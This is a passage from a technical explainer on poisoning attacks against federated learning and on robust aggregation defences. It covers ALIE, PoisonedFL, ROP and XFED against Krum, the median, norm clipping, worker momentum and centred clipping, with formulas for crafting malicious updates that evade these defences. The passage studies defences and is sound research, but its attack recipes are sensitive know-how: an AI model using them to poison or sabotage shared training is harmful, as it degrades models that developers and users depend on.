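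The experiments didn't include averaging with norm clipping, which seems an obvious compromise. Clipping would stop a single enormous update, and averaging would still dilute the malicious updates. But clipping would do little against the hidden attack, because its updates are not unusually long. On CIFAR-10, the diluted shift of 0.2σ was enough to cut accuracy from about 60% to 43%.

### Inner-product manipulation

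In the second standard attack of this kind, attackers send the honest average multiplied by −ε, where ε is a positive number chosen to suit the rule. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) point out in *Fall of Empires* that training makes progress only if the combined update agrees in direction with the true gradient, meaning that their inner product (the sum of the products of matching coordinates) is positive. Late in training the true gradient is close to zero while honest updates still vary, so the combined update can be close to the truth and yet point the wrong way. A small ε works against Krum. In their example, six honest values between 0 and 0.5 average 0.22, three attackers send −0.1, and Krum returns −0.1 because the attackers agree exactly and are close to the lowest honest values. A large ε works against the median. If honest contributors send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 and two attackers send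 −4 and −2, the median is −0.1, although the honest average is 0.1. The large-ε attack isn't hidden, and it relies on the attackers being almost half of the group. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 25 contributors, the median failed with 12 attackers and Krum with 11, but Krum withstood the attack when ε was 10. Xie and colleagues chose a new random set of attackers in every round, so the attack doesn't depend on the same contributors being hostile throughout.

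### How far the results carry

All these experiments used small image classifiers and a large share of attackers. For the earlier example of 65 hostile phones in a Gboard round of 6,500, the formula gives *z* = 0.012, because with so few attackers, almost half the honest phones would have to lie further out for the attackers' value to be the median. The attackers can send larger shifts without controlling the median, as the CIFAR-10 experiment shows, but a group making up 1% of the round has much less influence on the result than one making up 20%.

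The attacker's estimates also rely on everyone's data coming from the same source. Lasting differences between people's data (heterogeneity) widen the spread of honest updates, and Özfatura and colleagues note that this leaves an attack more room to hide. But these differences also make the attacker's contributors a less reliable sample of everyone else.

One NeurIPS reviewer also asked whether it was a tautology to show that defences fail when their assumptions don't hold, and wanted a closer analysis of which assumption was wrong. This objection has some merit, because Krum's guarantee requires honest updates to vary little compared with the true gradient. But Xie and colleagues point out that the gradient shrinks towards zero as training succeeds, so the assumption becomes less likely to hold as the model improves. Another reviewer asked why the experiments left out DRACO, a defence in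 which contributors duplicate some of each other's work so that the server can check it. The third noted that it was unclear from the evaluation whether the 12 attackers could see the honest contributors' data. If they could, the experiments would not support the claim that an attacker needs only its own data.

Researchers have kept testing new defences against the attack, but often without using its formula for *z*. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) sets *z* to 1. *Robust Collaborative Learning with Linear Gradient Overhead* (2022) chooses the attack's strength by trying many values. *FedSECA* (2024) reports that the value from the formula was ineffective in a cross-silo setting, where the contributors are typically a few organisations, and instead uses a value based on how much the attack harms an undefended model.

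The older rules still do badly on this test. In *A Mirror Descent-Based Algorithm for Corruption-Tolerant Distributed Gradient Descent* (2024), 30% of contributors attacked an MNIST model with *z* = 1.5. Accuracy under the trimmed mean and Krum fell significantly after the early rounds, but accuracy under the paper's own method did not.

Surviving the original attack is weaker evidence for a defence than it used to be. Özfatura and colleagues report that worker momentum combined with a form of clipping had performed impressively against both this attack and inner-product manipulation, until they redesigned the attacks to get around it. *Aggressive or Imperceptible, or Both* (2024) also points out that the original attacks are a limited test because both set their strength in advance and keep it fixed throughout training. Newer attacks optimise their strength, and Özfatura and colleagues cite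 work in which these did considerably more damage to the same defences.

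## What happens when an attacker pushes in one direction for thousands of rounds?

Many attacks recalculate the direction of their push every round. This can do a lot of damage in one round but much less over a whole training run, because opposite pushes in different rounds cancel out. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, measured how often this cancellation happens and built an attack, PoisonedFL, that never changes direction. (This is not the Xie who developed inner-product manipulation.) PoisonedFL reduced most of the models they tested to nearly random guessing.

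### How attacks cancel themselves

Each parameter in a malicious update has a sign, which shows whether the attacker is pushing that parameter up or down. The flipping rate is the share of signs that differ from those in the same contributor's previous update, averaged over the malicious contributors:

$$\text{flipping rate}_t = \frac{1}{md}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\mathbb{1}\big[\operatorname{sign}(u_{i,t}[j]) \neq \operatorname{sign}(u_{i,t-1}[j])\big]$$

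Here *m* is the number of malicious contributors and *d* the number of parameters.

Xie, Fang and Gong measured this flipping rate for two older attacks on an MNIST model protected by the trimmed mean. One of them, MPAF, pulls the model towards a random model that the attacker chose beforehand. Its flipping rate stayed above 35% throughout. The other, the Fang attack, is designed to move the combined update in each round as far as possible from what it would otherwise have been. In this test, the attacker could see every honest update in the round. For nearly 1,000 rounds the flipping rate was only about 10%, and the model made many errors. The rate then rose quickly and was above 40% for about the last 1,500 rounds, and the model ended up accurate.

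A rough calculation shows how much the flips cost the attacker. Suppose every push has the same size and each sign flips at random with probability *p* per round. After *T* rounds, a parameter has typically moved a distance of

$$\sqrt{T\,\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

pushes. Over 1,500 rounds that comes to 47 pushes at a flipping rate of 40% and 116 pushes at 10%. An attacker who never flips gets all 1,500. Even a fairly steady attack therefore wastes most of its effort.

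Real flips aren't random, and the two attacks probably flip for different reasons. MPAF pushes each parameter toward a fixed target value, so the push reverses once the parameter passes that value. The Fang attack pushes away from the honest update. Late in training, honest updates are mostly noise, so the direction of the attack would change from round to round.

But cancellation doesn't explain every weak attack. ALIE, the hidden attack described earlier, pushes each parameter the same way in every round, but in the same experiments it raised the error rate by at most about one percentage point under norm clipping. The paper reports flipping rates only for MPAF and the Fang attack, so it doesn't explain why ALIE failed.

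Before PoisonedFL, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues had smoothed malicious updates in *OBLIVION* by mixing each one with those of earlier rounds, and had concentrated the attack on the parameters that mattered most to accuracy. They report that this strengthened existing attacks by up to 39.2% in tests on three datasets and four aggregation rules. But smoothing only slows changes of direction. In the paper's worked example, the previous smoothed update has a weight of 0.2, so a push from three rounds ago counts for less than 1% of its original strength.

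### A fixed direction with an adjustable size

The PoisonedFL attacker first chooses at random, with equal probability, whether to push each parameter up or down. These choices form a list *s* of plus and minus ones, which stays the same throughout training. The attacker doesn't need to know which direction is harmful, because a network moved far enough in almost any random direction stops working. Six random directions on CIFAR-10 all produced error rates between 80% and 90% under the defences FLTrust and FLAME.

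In round *t*, every malicious contributor sends

$$u_t = k_t\,\lVert w_t - w_{t-1}\rVert\,(v_t \odot s)$$

where ⊙ means multiplying parameter by parameter. The attacker works out each part as follows:

- The length ‖*w*ₜ − *w*ₜ₋₁‖ is the distance that the model moved in the previous round. The attacker can calculate it because the server sends the current model to every participant, including the fake ones.
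- The vector *v*ₜ sets the relative sizes of the pushes on different parameters, so that the update resembles an honest one. To estimate it, the attacker takes the model's last change, subtracts its own previous push (scaled to the same length), drops the signs and rescales the remainder to length 1.
- The factor *k*ₜ starts at 8 and falls when the attack seems not to be working.

To find out whether the attack is working, the attacker counts the parameters that moved in the direction given by *s* over the last 50 rounds. If the server had filtered out all the malicious updates, about half would match by chance. In a model with a million parameters, about 501,200 matches are enough to rule out chance at the 1% level, so the attacker can detect a very slight effect. If the count is too low, the attacker multiplies *k* by 0.7, but never lets *k* fall below 0.5.

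With this feedback, the attacker doesn't need to know the defence. Whatever rule the server uses affects the next model, and the attacker adjusts to that effect. The attacker also needs no honest updates or training data.

The attack is slow only when a defence limits the size of each push. Suppose malicious contributors make up a sixth of the total and each sends an update eight times the model's last movement. Under plain averaging, they alone move the model 8/6, or about 1.33, times as far as it moved the round before. Ignoring the honest updates, the movement per round grows tenfold in eight rounds.

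### How eight defences did

The main tests had 1,200 honest contributors and 240 fake ones. The paper's figure of 20% fakes is relative to the honest contributors; fakes made up a sixth of the total. The server drew a tenth of all contributors for each round, or 144, including 24 fakes on average. Training lasted 6,000 rounds on MNIST and 10,000 on CIFAR-10, according to the supplement to the 2025 version of the paper.

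Xie, Fang and Gong tested PoisonedFL on five datasets, each with eight defences and with plain averaging, making 45 combinations. The attack raised the error rate by 15.84 to 90.67 percentage points. In 29 of the 45 cases, the final model was close to random guessing or worse. The conference version, Xie, Fang and Gong (2025), also claims that the attack breaks all eight defences and outperforms seven earlier attacks.

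The increase was largest under plain averaging, which has no defence, and smallest under FLAME, which groups contributors' models by direction and discards suspicious groups. On Purchase, a dataset of customers' shopping habits, the error rate under FLAME was 28%, compared with 12% without an attack. Purchase was also the only dataset where an older attack did clearly better than PoisonedFL. Under the trimmed mean, the Fang attack reached an error rate of 70% and PoisonedFL 54%. The Fang attacker had access to every honest update and knew the server's rule, while the PoisonedFL attacker had neither advantage.

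On the Purchase dataset, 32% of malicious updates got past Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages many selected updates, and 44% got past FLAME. FLTrust trains its own small model on 100 or 200 clean examples and gives more weight to updates that resemble the result, but it gave malicious updates slightly more weight on average than honest ones (0.008 versus 0.007). FLDetector flags contributors whose updates are inconsistent from round to round. It classed every fake contributor as honest because PoisonedFL's updates are unusually consistent.

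In tests on pictures of clothing, the attack worked almost equally well whether the server sampled 1% of contributors in each round or all of them, as one would expect when all the fake contributors push in the same direction.

### Norm clipping

Norm clipping is the clearest case of slow drift because the server accepts every malicious update and limits only its length. The table gives error rates in percent. "Random" is an older attack in which fake contributors send huge random vectors.

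| Dataset | No attack | Random | ALIE | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 90.3 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 15.6 | 16.5 | 16.0 | 86.3 |
| Purchase | 8.3 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 70.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.0 | 34.7 | 36.0 | 90.0 |
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 26.2 | 26.8 | 26.5 | 95.5 |

On MNIST, PoisonedFL raised the error rate by 88 points, more than it did in any other defended case. MPAF, the strongest older attack on MNIST, produced an error rate of 31%, but on CIFAR-10 it did as much damage as PoisonedFL.

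The comparison with the random attack comes closest to isolating the effect of a constant direction. After clipping, no update in either attack is longer than the limit *C*. If PoisonedFL's updates all reach the limit, they shift the average by *C*/6 in the same direction every round, which adds up to 1,000*C* after 6,000 rounds if nothing counteracts them. In the random attack, the 24 fake updates in a round largely cancel one another and leave a shift of about 0.034*C*. These shifts also largely cancel across rounds, so the typical total after 6,000 rounds is only about 2.6*C*. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of a constant direction over time, because the random updates point in different directions within each round as well as between rounds.

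Another test suggests that an attacker facing clipping needs only the constant direction. Xie, Fang and Gong replaced the carefully adjusted size with a factor of 100,000, and the attack remained about as effective under norm clipping, the median and the trimmed mean. It became much weaker under Multi-Krum and FLDetector, so adjusting the size helps mainly against defences like these, which discard whole updates or contributors.

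In the one-parameter bowl, honest training would eventually stop a push of fixed size, but in these networks it evidently didn't do so before the model was ruined. The limit may have contributed because it wasn't fixed. The server set *C* to the average length of the honest updates in each round, and those updates would presumably become longer as the model got worse, which would raise the limit.

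A model that guesses at random would fail any release test. Xie, Fang and Gong accept this and describe the attacker's aim as denial of service, in which the developer has to abandon the model. They show that clipping cannot contain a persistent push, but they do not show that a developer would fail to notice one.

### Could an attacker control a sixth of the contributors?

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2022) questions whether attacks from the research literature threaten systems in use. Two of its four authors worked at Google. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) cites it for the argument that attacks requiring collusion are impractical, because coordinating the devices takes a lot of resources and risks detection. *XFED* adds that attackers typically need about 20% of contributors, or 200,000 devices in a system with a million. For the Gboard populations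 described earlier, 20% would be between 160,000 and 3.3 million phones.

Xie, Fang and Gong reply that an attacker can simulate phones on a laptop with Android emulators (programs that imitate a phone) instead of hacking real ones, and they name Google's next-word prediction as a possible target. PoisonedFL suits this approach because it doesn't need honest training data, which a fake phone lacks. Older attacks work less well without such data. When they made the Fang attack rely on synthetic data reconstructed from the shared model, the error rate on MNIST under the median aggregation rule was 4.71%, compared with 4.72% without any attack.

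However, the experiments simulate the entire system, so they don't show that a real server would accept the emulated phones. Mouri and colleagues point out that running more fakes makes the server's checks on participants more likely to catch them. Both groups agree that the attack is much harder when the contributors are a few verified organisations, such as hospitals or banks.

The most useful evidence would be a test on a live system, with the operator's permission, that counted how many emulated devices were admitted and selected for training. If tens of thousands were, the cost of hacking phones would no longer matter. If the server rejected nearly all of them, the attacker would still have to compromise real devices, and the objection would stand.

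It would also help to know the smallest share of attackers that can do harm in a realistic number of rounds. On CIFAR-10, fakes equal to 5% of the honest number were enough to break every defence except Multi-Krum and FLAME. Under norm clipping, a group of that size can move the model by at most about 480*C* in 10,000 rounds. A group making up 1% of the total would need about 48,000 rounds to move it as far, or roughly 16 months at a hundred rounds a day. The longest Gboard run mentioned earlier had 3,600 rounds. This estimate is crude, because the damage may occur well before the full distance, and honest training may resist a weaker push better. But it suggests that a small group endangers a model that never stops training more than one that stops after a few weeks.

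Limits on how often each device can participate also matter. A fake contributor in the MNIST test took part in about 600 of the 6,000 rounds, while no Gboard phone contributed more than eight times to a model. If a server enforced that limit of eight, an attacker would need about 270,000 phones to fill a sixth of each 6,500-phone round for 2,000 rounds. Simulations that included such limits and the noise Google adds for privacy would test the objection more fairly than the standard setting does.

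### Attacks and defences since PoisonedFL

Mouri and colleagues designed their own attack, XFED, to avoid both coordination and fake contributors. They imagine malware that infects ordinary phones, waits until a phone takes part in training and then alters the phone's update. Each infected phone computes an honest update from its own data and adds a predefined harmful vector, without communicating with the other phones. It estimates how large this addition can be from the sequence of models the server has sent.

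Infected phones may still push in the same direction, because the definition of a non-colluding attack excludes only information shared after infection. Copies of the same malware could therefore carry the same vector in their code. Under XFED the phones don't need to coordinate, but the attacker still has to infect many of them.

Mouri and colleagues report that XFED got past eight defences and outperformed six earlier attacks in tests on six datasets. They concede that a trusted dataset on the server can reduce the damage, but object that holding such data violates a basic principle of federated learning. PoisonedFL had defeated FLTrust, which relies on such a dataset, so a trusted dataset may help more against some persistent attacks than others.

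An attacker can also increase its influence by taking part more often. *PoiSAFL* (Pang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studies servers that combine updates at regular intervals without waiting for slow contributors. The attack controls how often malicious contributors take part, and keeps the loss, confidence and distance of their models within the range of honest models. Because some of the updates these servers receive are based on older versions of the model, honest updates vary more and malicious ones are easier to hide.

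*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to defend against attackers who behave honestly in some rounds to gain trust. It assumes that at least two contributors are known to be honest. In each round, the server reduces all the updates to the two directions in which they vary most, and uses the distance between two trusted contributors' updates to decide how close together honest updates should be. It then groups the updates, keeps the group that best matches the trusted contributors and discards the other groups. A small neural network generates artificial points around the edge of the honest group, which help the server recover honest but unusual updates that the grouping left out.

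Zhang, Yang and colleagues report better results than existing defences on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a news-recommendation dataset, with both few and many attackers. Their method relies on some contributors being known to be honest, so Karimireddy and colleagues' lower limit on error does not apply to it.

But EnCAgg checks only a contributor's update in the current round, without adding up its earlier ones. A malicious update that stays close enough to the trusted ones can get through in one round and again in the next. The paper's analysis accounts for this and limits how far such an update can be from an honest one, but the limit grows with the number of parameters because the server checks distances in only two directions and the update can differ in all the others. In a network with millions of parameters, the limit is loose enough to allow a small push in the same direction every round.

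*Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) cites PoisonedFL as evidence that defences need a memory of earlier rounds. It also cites work on malicious contributors who disconnect and rejoin with a new strategy. If the server treats them as newcomers, its record of what they sent before is useless.

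## How does momentum expose a repeated push?

A system can have a memory of earlier rounds even if the server keeps no records. With worker momentum, every honest contributor stores a running average of its own gradients and sends that average in place of its latest gradient. Karimireddy and colleagues define it as

$$m_{i,t} = (1-\beta)\,g_{i,t} + \beta\,m_{i,t-1}$$

where *g* is the gradient that contributor *i* computes in round *t*, and β, a number between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the average forgets. With β = 0.9, the newest gradient has a weight of 10%, the one before it 9%, the next 8.1% and so on, so the average covers roughly the last ten rounds. With β = 0.99 it covers roughly the last hundred.

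Suppose a contributor's gradients consist of the right value, a constant push *b*, and fresh noise of standard deviation σ in every round. The weights add up to one, so the push comes through at full size. The noise partly cancels:

$$\mathrm{Var}(m) = \sigma^2(1-\beta)^2\left(1+\beta^2+\beta^4+\dots\right) = \frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}\,\sigma^2$$

Averaging reduces the standard deviation to 0.23σ at β = 0.9 and to 0.07σ at β = 0.99. A push of 0.3σ, which doesn't stand out among single gradients, is therefore 1.3 standard deviations of the averaged gradients in the first case and 4.2 in the second. Fewer than one honest average in 50,000 would lie 4.2 standard deviations out in that direction. However, a contributor's average that starts from zero takes about 22 rounds at β = 0.9, and 230 at β = 0.99, to reflect 90% of a constant push.

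Momentum is enough to separate the two worlds in the lower-bound proof described earlier, one where honest contributors occasionally send a 5 and one where attackers send all the fives. With momentum at β = 0.99, contributors in the first world send averages near 0.2, mostly between 0.06 and 0.34. In the second world, the honest contributors send exactly 0, whatever the attackers do. The median was 0 in both worlds without momentum, but is now about 0.19 in the first and 0 in the second, close to the correct value in each. The server doesn't need to identify contributors, because each honest contributor combines its own gradients across rounds.

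Özfatura and colleagues checked that ALIE, the hidden attack described earlier, is so harmful because it repeats its push. In a CIFAR-10 run without momentum, its pushes in consecutive rounds had an average cosine similarity of 0.94, so they pointed almost the same way. When the attackers reversed the sign of the push in every second round, training under the trimmed mean converged normally.

### What an adaptive attacker can still do

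An attacker who knows β can hide the push as well as before, but must make it about 4 times smaller at β = 0.9 and 14 times smaller at β = 0.99. In the one-parameter bowl, where the model comes to rest at a distance *b*/μ from the best value, that distance shrinks by the same factors. The excess loss is proportional to *b*², so it falls by factors of 19 and 199.

Some push always remains indistinguishable from honest variation. Raising β makes this push smaller but also makes the gradients in the average older. Their average age is β/(1 − β) rounds, which is 9 at β = 0.9 and 99 at β = 0.99. Old gradients give the slope at points the model has already left, so the server has to take smaller steps to keep them relevant.

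In *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* (2026), each contributor takes a running average of its running average. At β = 0.9 this almost halves the variance of the noise, so a push of 0.3σ is about 1.8 standard deviations of the averaged noise, up from 1.3. But a single average with β = 0.949 would have the same variance and nearly the same average age, about 18 rounds, so the second average gains very little on these two measures.

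### Why the contributors have to do the averaging

Developers often apply momentum at the server, after aggregation. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) calls it "distributed momentum" when contributors compute it themselves, before aggregation. If the server averages the contributions, the order makes no difference, because averaging the contributors' running averages gives the same result as taking a running average of the average contribution. With the median or Krum, the order matters because how far an attacker can shift the result depends on how widely the honest inputs spread.

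For example, suppose a fifth of a large group always sends very high values. If the server takes the median of the raw gradients, it gets the 62.5th percentile of the honest values, which is 0.32σ too high. Applying momentum afterwards doesn't cancel this error, because the same error enters the running average every round. If each contributor instead applies momentum before sending, the honest values are much closer together, and the same attack shifts the median by only 0.07σ at β = 0.9 or 0.02σ at β = 0.99.

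According to a summary by Özfatura and colleagues, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault concluded in 2021 that momentum strengthened existing defences when contributors applied it, but didn't serve the same purpose when the server applied it. This is consistent with theory, because the lower bound on error still applies to a server that averages only its own past results.

### Centred clipping

Since honest running averages change slowly, last round's result is a good guess at this round's. Karimireddy and colleagues built an aggregation rule on this. Ordinary norm clipping limits an update's distance from zero, while centred clipping limits its distance from a reference point *v*, normally the previous round's result:

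$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i - v)\,\min\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\lVert m_i - v\rVert}\right)$$

The number τ is the largest distance that counts in full. Suppose the five contributors from the first example now send running averages of 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.4 and 20. The previous result is 1.0 and τ is 0.5.

1. The server subtracts the reference from each value, which gives −0.2, 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 19.
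2. It shortens any difference longer than 0.5, so the 19 becomes 0.5.
3. It averages the differences, which add up to 0.8, and gets 0.16.
4. It adds this to the reference and returns 1.16.

The honest average is 1.075. If the attacker sends −20, the rule returns 0.96, so switching between the two extremes changes the result by only 0.2. Under norm clipping with a limit of 2, the same switch changed it by 0.8.

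The rule needs more passes when its reference is poor. Starting from 0, it reaches 0.5 after one pass, 0.96 after two and 1.15 after three. Karimireddy and colleagues allow several passes per round but found that one is often enough, because the previous round's result is usually a good reference.

Centred clipping keeps part of every update, which helps with rare data. On the unbalanced handwritten digits described earlier, rules based on the median could not exceed 75% accuracy because they learned only the two classes that made up 75% of the data. Centred clipping did not have this limit. It also needs less computation than Krum, because its work grows in proportion to the number of contributors, while Krum compares every pair. It can run under secure aggregation as well.

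### What the guarantee promises

Karimireddy and colleagues call a rule robust if the expected squared error of its result is at most *c*δρ², where ρ² is the expected squared distance between two honest inputs, δ is the attackers' share and *c* is a constant. No rule can get its error below the order of δρ², so reducing the error further requires a smaller ρ². Worker momentum reduces ρ² from about 2σ² to at most about 2(1 − β)σ² once the averages have built up over enough steps.

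Combining any robust rule with worker momentum gives, up to constants,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla f(x_{t-1})\rVert^2 \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac{1}{n}+\delta\right)}$$

The left side is the average squared slope over *T* rounds, which approaches zero as training reaches a point where small changes no longer help. The loss doesn't need to be bowl-shaped. On the right, σ²/*T* shows that noisier gradients need more rounds. The term 1/*n* is the ordinary benefit of more contributors. The term δ is the attackers' effect, which adding contributors doesn't reduce if attackers remain the same share of contributors.

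With 6,500 contributors, 1% of them hostile, the expression in brackets is 66 times as large as it is without attackers, so training needs 66 times as many rounds to reach the same bound. With 25 contributors, one of them hostile, training needs twice as many rounds.

Under this bound, the attackers' effect shrinks towards zero as *T* grows, whereas it can't fall below a floor under rules that ignore the sender. But the developer has to set both the step size and 1 − β in proportion to 1/√*T*, so a longer run needs a longer memory. If β and the step size stay fixed, the proof leaves a term of 10*c*δ(1 − β)σ² that further rounds don't remove. A model that trains indefinitely has no final *T* to base β on, so its developer has to accept such a term or keep lengthening the memory and shortening the steps.

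The constants are also too large to be useful. For centred clipping, Karimireddy and colleagues prove the result with *c* = 4,000 and at most 10% attackers. At 10%, the permitted error is 20 times the typical distance between two honest inputs. They say they didn't try to optimise these numbers. The proof shows how the error scales, but a developer can't use it to work out how far an attacker could move a particular model.

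A refinement corrects for the fact that the running average includes gradients computed on older models. Each contributor computes the gradient of its current batch on both the new model and the previous one, and uses the difference to adjust its running average for the model's latest update. The bound then falls in proportion to *T* to the power −2/3 instead of −1/2, but each round requires a second gradient. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) extends worker momentum to Muon, an optimiser that orthogonalises the momentum before each step. Its proof again relies on independent noise cancelling out.

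### Tests without an attack on the reference

Karimireddy and colleagues tested five rules, including centred clipping, on CIFAR-10 with 25 contributors and β set to 0, 0.9 or 0.99. Five contributors were malicious, except in the tests of inner-product manipulation, which used 11 because that attack needs almost half the group to be malicious. Momentum generally made training faster and more accurate under every rule, especially against ALIE and inner-product manipulation. Centred clipping did best in almost all the tests and performed nearly as well as training without attackers.

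The paper's main text gives the number of attackers as five, but its appendix gives 11 for all the attacks. The appendix also lists a strength of about 1.06 for ALIE, which matches the attack's formula for 11 attackers. For five, the formula gives only 0.25. If the appendix is right, the defence survived a much harder test than the main text describes. In either case, the attackers' share was above the 10% that the proof for centred clipping covers.

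### An attack centred on the reference point

Every participant can calculate the reference point by subtracting the server's latest model from the previous one and dividing by the step size. Özfatura and colleagues used this to design an attack called relocated orthogonal perturbation (ROP).

ALIE starts from the current honest average and adds a push. For example, consider a model with two parameters, where positions are measured from the reference point, the honest average is at (3, 0), and the clipping threshold τ is 1. An ALIE attacker who wants to push the second parameter by 1 sends (3, 1), which has length 3.16. Clipping shortens it to (0.95, 0.32), which removes two-thirds of the push and leaves an update that mostly helps honest training. A ROP attacker starts from the reference point instead and sends (0, 1), which has length 1, so clipping leaves the whole push intact. If five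 of 25 contributors do this, they move the result by 0.2 in the second parameter, and that result becomes the reference point for the next round.

To choose the direction, the attacker takes a vector of ones and removes the part that lies along a blend of the previous result (90%) and the current honest average (10%). The resulting push is at right angles to the blend, so it doesn't directly oppose training, and a check for updates that point backwards would miss it. The push also stays almost constant from round to round, because momentum makes the honest direction change slowly. Momentum also steadies ALIE. The cosine similarity of its consecutive pushes rose from 0.94 without momentum to 0.999 at β = 0.99.

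Screening updates by their angle to the reference point would make things worse. At β = 0.99 and τ = 1, the honest updates looked more suspicious than the malicious ones, because their average cosine similarity with the reference point was 0.04, compared with 0.27 for the malicious updates.

Özfatura and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with five malicious contributors among 25 and averaged five runs. The table gives accuracy in percent, with τ = 1 for centred clipping.

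| Rule and attack | β = 0 | β = 0.9 | β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred clipping, inner-product manipulation | 68.3 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| Centred clipping, ALIE | 36.9 | 80.1 | 84.6 |
| Centred clipping, ROP | 22.8 | 46.2 | 48.9 |
| Trimmed mean, ALIE | 49.6 | 71.8 | 82.9 |
| Trimmed mean, ROP | 60.7 | 61.9 | 65.9 |

Momentum worked about as well against ALIE as Karimireddy and colleagues had reported. But centred clipping lost roughly 35 percentage points against ROP even at β = 0.99, and the older trimmed mean did better. The test used a fair setting, since Karimireddy and colleagues multiply their default τ of 100 by 1 − β for this form of momentum, which gives 1 at β = 0.99.

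The attacker in these tests could see all the honest updates, but the attack was nearly as effective without them. When Özfatura and colleagues built the direction from the previous result alone, accuracy at β = 0.99 was 57%, compared with 49% under the full attack. Any participant who knows the step size could run this simpler version.

They also varied the number of attackers under centred clipping:

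| Malicious contributors out of 25 | ROP, β = 0 | ROP, β = 0.99 | ALIE, β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.4 | 85.1 | 86.7 |
| 2 | 45.1 | 79.6 | 86.8 |
| 3 | 34.4 | 65.9 | 85.9 |
| 5 | 22.8 | 48.9 | 84.6 |
| 7 | 22.6 | 45.8 | 80.0 |

Momentum still helps a lot against a single ROP attacker, which cut accuracy to about 60% without momentum but did almost no harm at β = 0.99. The collapse at five attackers doesn't contradict the convergence proof, because the proof only covers attacker fractions up to 10% and only the first two rows are below that. The ROP results do show that centred clipping with momentum can fail when a fifth of the contributors are attackers, contrary to what the original experiments suggested.

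### A harder reference point to guess

Özfatura and colleagues fixed the rule by using a series of reference points in each round. In sequential centred clipping, the server first sorts the contributors by the cosine similarity between their running averages and the previous result, then divides them into three clusters. It forms groups by drawing one contributor at random from each cluster, which makes nine groups when there are 25 contributors. The server averages the first group and clips that average around the previous result. The clipped average becomes the reference point for the second group, and so on.

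The attacker can calculate only the first reference point, because the later ones depend on the random draw. Similar malicious updates also tend to fall into the same cluster, so the rule spreads them over different groups, where honest updates dilute them. With β = 0.9, this rule brought accuracy close to the level reached without attackers. A variant that clips twice matched that level against ROP at every β, but did no better than ordinary centred clipping against the other attacks.

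The new rule has weaknesses. Özfatura and colleagues note that ALIE updates can end up in several clusters, so that two attackers land in the same group and reinforce each other. They recommend momentum partly to prevent this. They tested the new rule only against existing attacks, including ROP, which targets the old rule, centred clipping. Centred clipping had looked just as strong until someone designed an attack for it. The server also has to see individual updates to sort contributors, so the new rule is harder to combine with secure aggregation.

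### Momentum and privacy noise

Noise added for privacy makes momentum less effective at exposing a repeated push if each contributor adds its own, because the honest updates then spread more widely. If the noise triples their standard deviation, β has to rise from 0.9 to about 0.988 to expose the same push equally well. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that attackers can exploit such noise to hide backdoors from six existing defences.

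*DP-BREM* (2023) avoids this by adding noise only after the server has aggregated the contributors' running averages, so the robust rule works on the narrower spread. The privacy calculation must account for momentum, because a training example that enters a running average keeps influencing later rounds. In tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, the method produced more accurate models than the alternatives at the same level of privacy and withstood strong attacks.

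This arrangement requires contributors to trust the server with their individual averages. A second version, DP-BREM+, removes this need with secure multiparty computation, in which several parties compute a result together without revealing their inputs to one another. It protects contributors' privacy even if the server is malicious, but it can only resist malicious contributors if the server follows the rules. Both versions guarantee privacy for single training records, which is weaker than guaranteeing it for everything one person has typed.

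### Contributors who rarely take part

Karimireddy and colleagues analyse an algorithm in which every contributor takes part in every round, and Özfatura and colleagues make the same assumption. That assumption suits a group of hospitals or banks, but each phone takes part only occasionally, at most eight times per model for Gboard.

Eight gradients are too few to average away much noise. Even with equal weights, the standard deviation falls only to σ/√8, or 0.35σ, so a push of 0.3σ reaches at most 0.85 standard deviations, however high β is. An attacker with enough phones can also spread the push among them so that no single phone sends it often.

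The starting value also causes a problem. If a phone's running average starts at zero and β is 0.99, its first message is only 1% as large as its gradient, and after eight contributions the average has still reached only 8% of full size. People who rarely take part would have almost no influence. The convergence proof instead sets the first average equal to the first gradient. This restores the size but also the full noise, because the first gradient still carries 93% of the weight after eight contributions. Newcomers' updates would vary as much as raw gradients, and attackers could hide among them.

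The gradients would also be stale. With the German Gboard model's minimum gap of 212 rounds, a phone's first gradient would be at least 1,484 rounds old by its eighth contribution. Some of the other Gboard models finished training in fewer rounds than that. Honest phones that took part at different times would send averages based on very different versions of the model, which would widen the spread that momentum is meant to narrow. The original form of the correction for the model's latest move doesn't solve this, because it assumes the phone also took part in the previous round.

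Momentum is still somewhat useful when sampling is less extreme. In the MNIST test of PoisonedFL described earlier, each contributor took part in about one round in ten. At β = 0.9, a contributor's running average would reach 90% of its full weight after 22 contributions, or about 220 of the 6,000 rounds. The gradients in it would be about 90 rounds old on average, compared with nine if the contributor took part in every round, so the server would have to change the model more slowly for them to remain reasonably accurate.

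## How do running totals for each contributor catch slow attacks?

Momentum weakens a repeated push, but the attacker can keep pushing. A server that knows who sent each update can remove the attacker. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) does this with an algorithm called SafeguardSGD, which adds up each contributor's updates and removes contributors whose totals stray too far from the rest.

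### Two totals per contributor

The server keeps two running totals of each contributor's gradients, one over a short window of rounds and one over a long window. Each has the form

$$B_{i,t} = \sum_{k=t_0}^{t} \frac{g_{i,k}}{|G_k|}$$

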